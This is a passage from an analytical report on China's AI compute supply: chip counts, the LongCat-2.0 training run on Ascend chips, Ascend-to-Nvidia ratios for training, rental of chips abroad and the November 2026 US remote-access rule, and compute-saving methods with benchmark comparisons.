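But the 2.2 million figure comes from a rough assumption, and not all idle chips could be used for training. Chips that are still being shipped will soon be available, but those a company reserves for the evening peak can't be used in a training run that lasts for months. Others may be idle because they are too old or don't work with the chips a lab already has. ChinaTalk notes that training needs China's best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, so the country might have plenty of compute for inference and still be short of it for training. That would explain why compute is rationed even though some chips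 are idle.

In November 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told participants in an international programming contest that he expected an oversupply of compute, Caixin Global (2025) reports. The minutes, *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025), show that more than 110 coaches and prize-winners attended, so he was addressing students and teachers rather than giving investors a forecast. Ren also has a reason to play down a shortage that US sanctions on his company helped to cause.

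No surplus has appeared so far. In the year after Ren's remarks, Chinese model companies rationed their users, the largest internet companies competed for Ascend chips, and Huawei fell behind on orders. A surplus could still come. Liang wants to buy every reasonably priced chip he can find, but he also told investors that demand, not compute, would eventually limit sales of the current generation of AI to businesses. If he is right, inference might one day leave chips free for training, and China's total compute would matter less than it does now.

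### How many labs the total can support

RAND argues that a low compute total limits the number of labs and users more than it limits any single model. RAND compares AI systems to virtual employees. With ten times the compute, the United States could put about ten times as many to work, in drug discovery and logistics as well as in AI research.

By the earlier estimates, a lab that wanted to finish one frontier-scale run and all the research for it within a year would need up to 257,000 H100e, or 9 per cent of China's 2.8 million. Four such labs, the most that Liang expects to survive, would need up to about 1 million. Adding the 431,000 that ChinaTalk counts for inference brings the requirement to almost 1.5 million, which is about half of the national total but four-fifths of the compute located inside China. This figure does not allow for growth in the number of users, or for chips that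 are too weak or too scattered to help.

Concentrating all the compute in one lab would avoid that problem, but the government would have to pick the right lab in advance. Few people would have chosen DeepSeek before 2024 or Moonshot before K3. A country with more chips can let several labs try different ideas and see which succeed.

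## Which chips can work together in one training run

Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange data, so they need fast links, compatible software and similar speeds. A country's total chip count doesn't account for these requirements. Meituan's LongCat-2.0, the largest known training run on Chinese-made chips, used about 50,000 of them and needed about one twenty-fourth of the computation that Liang's 800-billion-parameter model would. Training Liang's model on Ascend chips in two and a half months would probably take 330,000 to 500,000 of them in one cluster.

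### What the chips have to exchange

Training proceeds in steps. In each step the cluster runs a batch of text through the model, works out how every parameter should change, and makes the changes before the next step begins. A model with more than a trillion parameters doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so engineers divide the work in several ways at once:

- Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a layer of the model between chips, which then have to combine their partial results.
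- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different groups of chips, which pass their results along.
- Expert parallelism spreads the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model over many chips and sends each token to the ones it needs.
- Data parallelism runs several copies of the model on different text and combines their proposed changes at the end of the step.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, profiles a training step of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Communication took 52 per cent of the chips' running time. Tensor and data parallelism accounted for 25 percentage points of this, pipeline parallelism for 19 and expert parallelism for 8. The chips spent much of the pipeline time waiting, because some groups had more work than others.

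When a training run divides work equally among its chips, the faster chips have to wait for the slowest ones. Suppose a lab has 10,000 H100s and adds 10,000 Ascend 910Bs, each about a third as fast. The combined capacity is equivalent to about 13,300 H100s. But with an equal split, the H100s spend two-thirds of their time waiting, and the whole cluster is only as fast as about 6,700 H100s, slower than the original 10,000 alone.

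Engineers could give the slower chips less work, but chips from different makers also use different software, communication systems and number formats. Cunningham finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single large model across several makers' chips. Chinese platforms such as SenseTime's SenseCore can send separate jobs to different kinds of hardware, which is much easier than splitting one training run across them. A lab could use its mismatched chips for experiments and fine-tuning and keep its largest uniform cluster for the main run.

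Failures also become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each chip broke down once every five years, a cluster of 50,000 would have about 27 breakdowns a day. Each breakdown can stop thousands of other chips until the software replaces the broken chip and restarts training from a saved copy of the model.

### Why weaker chips suit inference better

To generate text, a chip must load the model's active parameters from memory for every new token, and it does little arithmetic with each parameter. In training, it can apply each loaded parameter to thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic speed matters more.

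The H20 does arithmetic so slowly that a training run of the size Liang described would need about 830,000 H20s, more than half of those in China, even if they worked together perfectly.

Huawei's newer chips also lag Nvidia's more in arithmetic speed than in memory. By Cunningham's estimates, an Nvidia GB300 has about five times the arithmetic speed of an Ascend 950DT but only twice its memory capacity and bandwidth. For inference, the GB300 is about three times as fast, and the two chips use roughly the same energy per token.

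Inference needs fewer chips working together than training does. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends into one large machine, which is about the right size for serving a model like DeepSeek V4. A second machine in another city can serve other users without exchanging data with the first. A country with hundreds of scattered clusters of this size could run a large AI service but would struggle to pre-train a frontier model.

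### LongCat-2.0

In mid-June 2026, Shen knew of no top Chinese model pre-trained on domestic chips (*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, 2026). Two weeks later, the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which was trained on domestic chips. *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) compares it to DeepSeek's flagship, which has the same number of parameters.

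Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of more than 50,000 domestic chips, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. The model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, lists more than 35 trillion training tokens and about 48 billion active parameters. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a little under half as much as Kimi K3.

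Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days. The estimate assumes a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 30 per cent, which Huawei reported for an earlier model, Pangu Ultra, trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. It also assumes that the cluster made progress only 40 to 75 per cent of the time, because of failures, restarts and communication delays.

Two of Meituan's own figures support the estimate. In *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 数智前线 quotes the company as saying that pre-training took a little over a month. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports a steady speed of more than a trillion tokens a day. At that speed, 35 trillion tokens would take at most 35 days.

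According to TechRadar, memory was the main bottleneck because each chip had much less than the 80 gigabytes on Nvidia's H800. When chips have less memory, engineers must divide the model into smaller pieces and the chips must communicate more, which slows training. The training software used in *SLAI T-Rex* keeps a precise copy of each parameter and two running averages of its past changes, which together take 12 bytes per parameter. For 1.6 trillion parameters, that is 19 terabytes, enough to fill 300 chips with 64 gigabytes each before they store anything else.

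Meituan designed both the model and the cluster around these limits. It divided the work in six ways and moved some of the model's knowledge into a 135-billion-parameter table of common token patterns, which chips can look up instead of calculating. It also grouped the chips into superpods of up to 48 machines with fast internal links. Cunningham reports that, according to the company, this layout increased training speed by about 30 per cent.

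#### What Meituan left out

Meituan did not name the chip, but 数智前线 reports that it was an Ascend. Cunningham thinks it was probably the 910B, which has 64 gigabytes of memory, and rules out the newer 910C because it has 128. But a 910C consists of two halves with 64 gigabytes each, and *SLAI T-Rex* treats each half as a separate processor. Meituan may have counted the same way, so the 910C is still possible. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* notes that outside observers had inferred that the chip was a 910C, partly from the memory size.

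The company also didn't publish its MFU, failure rate or time lost to restarts. 杨 reports that engineers cut the daily failure rate by more than 70 per cent and raised MFU 1.5-fold, but without the starting values, readers can't tell how good the final ones were.

At the reported speed of a trillion tokens a day, each of the 50,000 chips performed about 6.7 × 10^13 useful FLOP per second. That is roughly 20 per cent of peak speed if the chips were 910Bs, which have about a third of an H100's peak, or about 17 per cent if Meituan counted each half of a 910C as a chip. Either way, the cluster did as much useful computation as roughly 12,000 H100s running at 30 per cent MFU with no interruptions.

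By this measure, LongCat used 0.04 per cent of the chip-hours China's total could provide in a year. But 50,000 chips would be 8 per cent of all the 910Bs ChinaTalk counts, and Meituan needed them in one place for over a month.

Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier version of the model because training had gone wrong. If so, Chinese engineers can keep a very large domestic cluster stable for weeks. The model is good but not at the frontier. The Decoder reports that it beat GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-bench Pro, a difficult programming test, but trailed them on several others. According to Cunningham, it scored near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, in outside tests.

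### How many Ascends replace one Nvidia chip

Liang's estimate of 200,000 Ascend 950s or 50,000 GB300s implies a ratio of four to one. Cunningham considers this reasonable for inference but much too favourable to Huawei for training:

| What is compared | Ascends per GB300 | Ascends to replace 50,000 GB300s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | 2 | 100,000 |
| Peak arithmetic and inference | 3 to 5 | 150,000 to 250,000 |
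| Liang's figure | 4 | 200,000 |
| Training, after losses | 8 to 10 | 400,000 to 500,000 |

The training ratio is higher than the ratio of peak speeds because Cunningham expects an Ascend cluster to lose more time to communication and failures. How much more is a modelling assumption. In the same model, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would train Kimi K3 in 49 days, while 50,000 GB300s would take about five. At those speeds, the Ascends would do useful arithmetic at 23 per cent of their peak 16-bit rate and the GB300s at 45 per cent. If the GB300s reached only 30 per cent, the rate assumed earlier for Liang's run, one GB300 would replace six or seven Ascends, and Liang's run would need about 330,000 Ascends.

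LongCat's training run provides a real-world check. At its pace, finishing a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 75 days would take about 530,000 of the same chips. If LongCat used 910Bs, switching to the faster 950s would cut that to about 350,000. This optimistically assumes that a cluster seven times as large as LongCat's would be just as efficient.

Liang's 200,000 Ascend chips could probably still complete the run, but it would take four to six months rather than two and a half months. A lab could accept that delay for one model, though each extra month gives its competitors more time to release something better.

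The same correction applies to DeepSeek's existing supply. By Cunningham's ratio, its 16,000 Ascends are equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s for training, not the 4,000 B-series chips that Liang mentioned.

The lab would need 330,000 to 500,000 Ascend 950s in one cluster. That is only 6 to 9 per cent of China's total compute, measured in H100e, but 44 to 67 per cent of the 750,000 Ascend 950s that Huawei aims to ship in 2026.

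### Pre-training and post-training

Reports that a company "trained" a model on Huawei chips can refer to different kinds of work. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, Huawei announced that its Ascend chips supported the model, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training. Neither specified which stage of training. 数智前线 cites media reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips and adapted it to Ascend chips for inference.

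Much of post-training resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, many separate copies of the model attempt tasks and other models score the attempts, so most of the chips don't need to stay synchronised. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends could serve its current users and do much of its post-training, but sees no evidence that DeepSeek used them to pre-train V4.

Some post-training is as demanding as pre-training in each step. *SLAI T-Rex* describes continued training of all of V4-Pro's parameters on Ascend 910Cs to make the model better at operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and logistics. With publicly available settings, the team achieved an MFU of only 11.67 per cent. It then raised this to 34.22 per cent in several ways:

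- It halved the degree of tensor parallelism in the attention layers, from four chips to two, which reduced communication.
- It divided the pipeline into smaller stages so that chips spent less time waiting for each other.
- It moved some training data out of the chips' memory and fetched it back while other calculations were running.
- It used an AI agent, AuraKernel, to rewrite slow parts of the software, and merged many small operations into fewer large ones.

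Much of the original inefficiency came from generic software that used the Ascend hardware poorly and split a training step into more than 200,000 separate operations. V4's design also contributed, because one operation in its attention mechanism took 17 per cent of the chips' calculating time, but their arithmetic units were idle for more than 90 per cent of that time, mostly waiting for data.

The final MFU is about what DeepSeek achieved with V3 on Nvidia H800s. If Ascends could sustain it during pre-training, their disadvantage would come mainly from lower peak speed and interruptions, and Cunningham's ratio of eight to ten would be too high for the 910C. But specialising a finished model is a much smaller job than pre-training one. It doesn't test whether tens of thousands of chips can sustain that MFU for a month, so LongCat's 17 to 20 per cent is the better guide for now.

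Raising MFU from 11.67 to 34.22 per cent would let a lab do the same run with about a third of the chips. A few dozen skilled engineers could therefore help a lab with Ascends more than a large new delivery would, and the national total doesn't include engineers.

### The largest Chinese sites

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e, about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. The estimate relies on satellite images of cooling equipment, company statements and the efficiency of the Ascend 910B and 910C chips that Epoch AI thinks the site uses.

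The site's first building, with 19,000 H100e, was running by June 2025. A second brought the total to 41,000 in May 2026, and a third brought it to 81,000 in August. Epoch AI expects another building to raise the total to 104,000 in late December 2026, and one with Ascend 950s to raise it to 141,000 in early 2028.

If all 81,000 H100e worked together at 30 per cent MFU without interruptions, they could finish the run Liang described in about 116 days. At LongCat's 20 per cent, the run would take almost six months. Colossus 2 could finish it in about eight days at 30 per cent.

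So Horinger might already have enough chips for one frontier-scale run, if Huawei gave them all to one lab. But satellite images don't show whether fast links connect the buildings, and the largest building has only about 40,000 H100e. Adding Ascend 950s later would also make the site's chips more mixed, so its total compute could grow faster than the largest run it can support.

Other known clusters are smaller. 数智前线 reports that Baidu switched on 34,000 of its own Kunlun chips in April 2025 and trained its Ernie 5.1 model on Kunlun hardware. The speech-recognition company iFlytek has been building a cluster of about 30,000 Ascends since 2024. Chinese companies can therefore train on several makers' chips, but each maker's chips form a separate pool.

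### Joining distant sites

A lab without one large site might try to connect several smaller ones. Tensor parallelism would be far too slow over long distances because the chips exchange data within every layer. With data parallelism, each site could hold a complete copy of the model and exchange its proposed parameter changes with the others only once per step.

Two sites training a model with 1.6 trillion parameters together would have to exchange 3.2 terabytes of parameter changes at each step, at two bytes per parameter. This would take about 26 seconds over a dedicated line of one terabit per second. The V4-Pro step in *SLAI T-Rex* took roughly 78 seconds, so the sites would lose up to a quarter of their time unless they could calculate while the data travelled. Over a line of 100 gigabits per second, the exchange would take more than four minutes.

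Sites could exchange model updates less often or compress them, but either method might produce a worse model. Meituan and the Shenzhen team measured their results on chips inside one cluster, so those results don't show how well either method would work between cities. Until a lab publishes results from training a model of this size across distant sites, it is safer to treat such sites as separate clusters.

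### Jensen Huang's argument

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks China can overcome these problems by using more chips. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Jensen Huang*, he said that China already had more than enough compute to train a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which he claimed had needed only a "fairly mundane" amount. He argued that AI is a parallel computing problem, so a country with cheap energy and empty data centres can simply "gang up more chips". He also said that most current models were trained on Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that China's 7-nanometre chips are essentially equivalent to them.

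Huang gave no figures for Mythos. He also wants permission to sell more chips to China, and export controls look less useful if China has enough compute without those chips.

ChinaTalk replied that Huang was confusing different kinds of chips. His claim that China makes 60 per cent of the world's "mainstream" chips seems to refer to older types used in cars and washing machines, and AI chips are a tiny part of China's output. Nvidia's B200 does about 20,000 times as much arithmetic as a typical car chip. It also has a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, compared with 3.2 for Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huang had answered a similar objection by saying that Huawei is a networking company, but ChinaTalk argues that links between chips can never be as fast as a chip's own memory.

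Huang is right that many weak chips can train a large model together. Meituan trained one on 50,000 chips, and *SLAI T-Rex* credits Huawei's fast links with keeping the overhead of expert parallelism low. Electricity probably wouldn't prevent a larger run. At Horinger's density of about 480 H100e per megawatt, 500,000 Ascend 950s would need roughly 520 megawatts, a little over three times what that site uses now.

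ChinaTalk also warns that slow links can make training fail, because updates arrive late and pull the model in different directions. That can happen if chips keep training without waiting for each other's updates. In the usual method they wait, so slow links mainly make training take longer.

The number of suitable chips is a bigger problem for Huang's argument. If eight to ten 910Cs replace one GB300 in training, a run needing 50,000 GB300s would require 400,000 to 500,000 910Cs, out of the 650,000 that ChinaTalk counts in China. The chips exist, as Huang says, but nobody has put close to that many in one cluster, and other users would have to give up most of theirs.

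Huang said in the interview that China was already past the level of compute that worried Patel. Patel later objected that any additional compute helps a lab train a better model or run more copies of it, so there is no single threshold for a country to pass. Huang answered that any additional sales also benefit the American technology industry. China clearly has enough domestic chips to train models the size of LongCat or V4-Pro, but Chinese labs don't act as if Ascends were a good substitute for Nvidia chips in a run ten or twenty times larger. Cunningham notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

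## Renting chips abroad and the US rule of November 2026

Chinese labs can train on Nvidia chips that never enter China by renting them in data centres that foreign companies own, often in Southeast Asia. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has restricted rentals above the equivalent of about 760 H100s at one site, which is far too few for a large training run. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major models to at least double if it loses its foreign chips entirely, even though the number of chips inside China would not fall.

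### How a lab trains on chips it never imports

Sellers need a US licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going, so a Chinese company can't avoid the export controls just by building its own data centre in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, repeated the licence requirement in guidance in May.

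So a company from another country has to own the chips. It buys them from Nvidia or a server maker, installs them and leases computing time to the Chinese lab. The lab's engineers send their software and training data to the site, control the run from China and download the finished model.

Until November 2026, US law allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that the US government largely chose this system. He cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found Malaysian data centres had become a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies.

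The arrangements can involve several companies. According to a New York Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL. ByteDance uses Oracle's cluster in Johor, and ChinaTalk also mentions a project between ByteDance and a smaller provider, Aolani Cloud.

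It isn't clear whether each of these sites is used for training or inference. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asia, and that DeepSeek was an exception because it trained in China. Moonshot's and Z.ai's worries about their next models suggest that both companies also use foreign chips for development, not only to serve customers.

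### Whether distance prevents training

ChinaTalk counts about a million H100e of rented chips but doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large-scale training, "due to latency requirements". Latency is the delay before data sent over a network arrives.

Distance from China probably does not hinder a training run at a single site abroad, because the chips exchange data with each other inside the data centre. The engineers only need to send instructions and check on progress, and a message from Beijing to Johor and back takes perhaps a tenth of a second.

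Moving the data isn't a serious obstacle either. At four bytes per token, 35 trillion tokens of text take up 140 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line could carry in about a day and a half. Sending back a finished model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take about 75 minutes at two bytes per parameter. Images and video would take longer.

Latency would matter if a lab tried to combine chips in Malaysia with chips in China in one training run. ChinaTalk may have meant this, and latency is a good reason not to treat the million rented H100e as one pool. But some foreign sites are big enough for a run on their own. The DayOne site in Johor has about seven times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, although nobody has shown how much of it Chinese companies use.

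A commenter on ChinaTalk's article thought that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger barrier than latency. That seems right for adapting a model to Chinese customers or serving them, because a lab may be unable to send their records or conversations to Malaysia. The restrictions should affect pre-training much less, since it relies mainly on public text. A lab could pre-train a model abroad and do the work that involves sensitive data at home, since weaker chips are also more useful for that work than for pre-training.

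### What the rule requires

The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), presents the rule as a way to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. The rule applies to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

Anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies Chinese companies with a "significant" amount of computing power. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers also needs a licence if it later starts to supply them on that scale. The bureau will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban.

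Law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or roughly 300 of the newer B200s.

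A lab that stayed just below the threshold could still train a model, but not a large one. The table uses the earlier chip-hour estimates for four final training runs.

| Run | H100e-hours | Time on 760 H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9 million | 16 months |
| Kimi K3 | 22 million | 3.3 years |
| Liang's large model | 225 million | 34 years |

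The threshold also applies to the total across "linked" data centres, which share resources and work as one system, so a lab can't avoid it by renting 700 H100s in each of ten connected buildings.

The rule restricts inference less than training. Huawei's CloudMatrix, which is about the right size for serving DeepSeek V4, equals only about 300 H100e, so even a site below the threshold could run two machines of that size. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training back to China and run inference abroad. This would reduce the rule's effect, because labs could train on the chips in China that now serve foreign users. It would help less if most of those chips were H20s or others that are slow at training.

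The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products, so ByteDance could keep renting large numbers of chips for that purpose. An operator would need some way to check that its customer wasn't also using those chips to train language models.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Oracle could therefore add chips in Johor without this licence, but it would still need a separate licence to rent a large number of them to ByteDance.

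### What remains open

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for operators that want to keep buying Nvidia chips, but weaker for those that already have all the chips they need. Many existing rentals can presumably continue for now, so any delays the rule causes may take months to appear.

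The number of licences the bureau grants will matter more than the exact threshold. If it approves most applications from large cloud companies, Chinese labs could keep much of their access, but under closer supervision. If it rejects them all, ChinaTalk's central estimate of the compute available to China could fall from 2.8 million towards 1.8 million H100e.

The definition of linked data centres is also uncertain. Morrison Foerster lists balancing workloads between sites as one sign of a link, and companies often do this when they serve users from several data centres. Read strictly, the rule could therefore cover a group of small inference sites. The firm advises companies to comment on the threshold and how the bureau adds sites together. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change both.

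Renting chips located in the United States may be another gap in the rule. The official summary describes restrictions on shipments to overseas data centres, and a chip that stays in the United States is not exported. ChinaTalk's count of rented chips includes some at American sites.

Morrison Foerster also considers some of the bureau's statements about the legality of past rentals open to dispute. If the bureau penalizes arrangements that companies had believed were lawful, operators may avoid Chinese customers even where the new rule would allow them.

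### Suppliers are already going further than the rule

China's access to chips was shrinking before the rule took effect. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia's partners faced a quota of 51 per cent non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million.

Suppliers then became stricter. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes a CNBC report that companies selling Nvidia chips told neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI chips, that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms. The rule allows rentals below the threshold, and larger ones with a licence, but a neocloud that depends on these sellers might have to turn away Chinese customers in both cases.

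In early December, Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that suppliers and investors were holding back from anything related to China. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The Business Times quotes a market price of $7.19 per hour for a B300 in late November. At that price, $12.58 billion would rent about 200,000 B300s for one year or 40,000 for five. Even 40,000 B300s equal about 100,000 H100e, almost enough for the run that Liang described.

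This conversion is rough because large customers with long contracts usually pay less per hour, and some of the business may have involved customers outside China. A delayed contract could still go ahead if the operator gets a licence.

The hourly price of renting a B300 had fallen by 7 per cent since the end of October, and Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The drop is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, though it may have other causes. If American companies sign long contracts for the capacity, Chinese labs may not get it back even if the bureau later grants licences.

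### The expected delays at Moonshot and Z.ai

The most direct evidence about the effect on labs comes from unnamed people cited in a Business Times report of 26 November. They said Moonshot normally expects about six months between major releases, but that the gap could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing power.

If development time depended only on compute, a doubling would mean about half of Moonshot's research compute is abroad. That is plausible because the company reportedly trained Kimi K3 partly on Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips, which US controls are meant to keep out of China. But Moonshot also wants its next model to be much larger, which could lengthen the interval anyway. The forecast is also for a complete loss of access, which has not happened.

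Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, was planned for November and is already late. One of the unnamed sources said the new restrictions could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The rule can't explain much of the delay so far, because it took effect in the same month Z.ai had planned to release the model. The same source partly blamed the delay on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes Chinese developers as under pressure from Washington and American rivals. Z.ai's case is therefore weaker evidence about compute than Moonshot's.

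In the meantime, Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November, building it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion.

### Why the domestic stock may not help

If Moonshot's forecast is right, a lab can lose half its speed without China losing any chips. The domestic stock looks more than large enough to replace what Moonshot would lose, since a run the size of K3's would occupy less than 1 per cent of it for three months. But other companies hold those chips, and many of the chips are too slow or too scattered for training. Moonshot would have to find an owner willing to rent out a large cluster of good chips.

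People who think the national total is the binding constraint can also explain the delay. Rented chips are part of that total. Labs that lost them would all look for replacements in China at once, raising prices even for labs that had never used foreign chips. Moonshot could replace its rentals more easily if more good chips were available in China.

So the forecast counts against using the domestic total to measure what one lab can train, but it doesn't show that totals are irrelevant. The concentration view would have stronger support if Moonshot lost its foreign chips and then kept to its schedule by renting more from Alibaba or another Chinese company, because that would mean China had enough suitable chips and only needed to divide them differently.

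Moonshot released K3 in July 2026 and, on its usual schedule, would release a successor in about January 2027. An on-time release would be weak evidence about the rule's effect, because Moonshot could have done most of the training before the licensing deadline in February. The model after that, due around mid-2027, will be a better test. If it is late, and the only other delays are at labs that had also relied on foreign chips, that would suggest the loss of those chips was the cause. If DeepSeek and other labs that train mainly in China are late as well, the shortage may have spread, or American safeguards against distillation may be slowing all of them.

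## Getting similar results with less compute

Chinese models have come within a few points of leading American ones on a broad index of capability with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But any lab can reach a given level of capability with less compute if it gets there later, and American labs can use most of the same efficient methods on far more chips. The result is therefore weak support for the view, held by some people, that China's chip total matters little. A shortage of compute seems to delay Chinese labs more than it stops them.

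### Methods that save compute

Mixture-of-experts models reduce the arithmetic per token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, so its training took about one twenty-seventh of the FLOP that using all of them would have taken. A model that used all 2.8 trillion would probably be better, so the saving at equal quality is smaller. The idle parameters also take up memory, which is a drawback on chips with little of it.

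Sparse attention reduces the compute needed to process long texts. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek's V3.2 picks out the earlier tokens that seem most relevant. If a model picked 2,000 tokens at the end of a 100,000-token document, it would make one-fiftieth as many comparisons there, though choosing the tokens would take some lighter computation. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the analyst Brendan Burke, who says Chinese labs have made these calculations about ten times simpler. The six-FLOP rule ignores attention, so this saving doesn't appear in the earlier estimates of training runs. Sparse attention helps most with long conversations and AI agents, so it benefits inference and reinforcement learning more than pre-training.

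Low-precision arithmetic lets a chip do more operations per second, though the number of operations stays the same. It also saves memory. A model of K3's size takes up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Alibaba's Qwen models can halve memory use with lower precision without performing worse, and Moonshot has built 4-bit precision into training itself.

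Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. In DeepSeek's GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times and training rewards the attempts that beat the group's average. This removes the need for the second model that older methods used to predict how well each attempt should go. Better data also helps. Olmo 3, an American open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, partly through distillation.

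Labs can also copy ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's version, R1, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

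### Scores and training compute

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that a statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong AI models from weak ones. The statistical model then gives each AI model the score that best predicts all its results. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

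Epoch AI also publishes estimates of training compute for some of the models:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training FLOP | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145 |
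| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

R1 came within about two points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an eighth of the compute, and the margins of error overlap. Qwen3 used about a hundredth as much compute as Grok 4 and scored two points lower, although Epoch AI thinks xAI's models are inefficient for their size. An Alibaba model also scored five or six points higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with almost the same compute, but gpt-oss-120b was a small open model and not OpenAI's best effort.

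So training compute alone is a poor guide to how good a model will be. However, the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and all the figures leave out the compute used for experiments. If a lab trained its model on a rival's outputs, its figure also leaves out the compute the rival used to build its model.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

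Epoch AI's newer figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open models have been behind by an average of four months, or 8 points. The comparison is a reasonable proxy for China's position because many of the strongest open models are Chinese. But the shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in points, because the same number of points corresponds to fewer months when American models improve faster. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models in Epoch AI's table were about 9 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, hardly more than the 8 points in 2026.

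The lag also varies between subjects:

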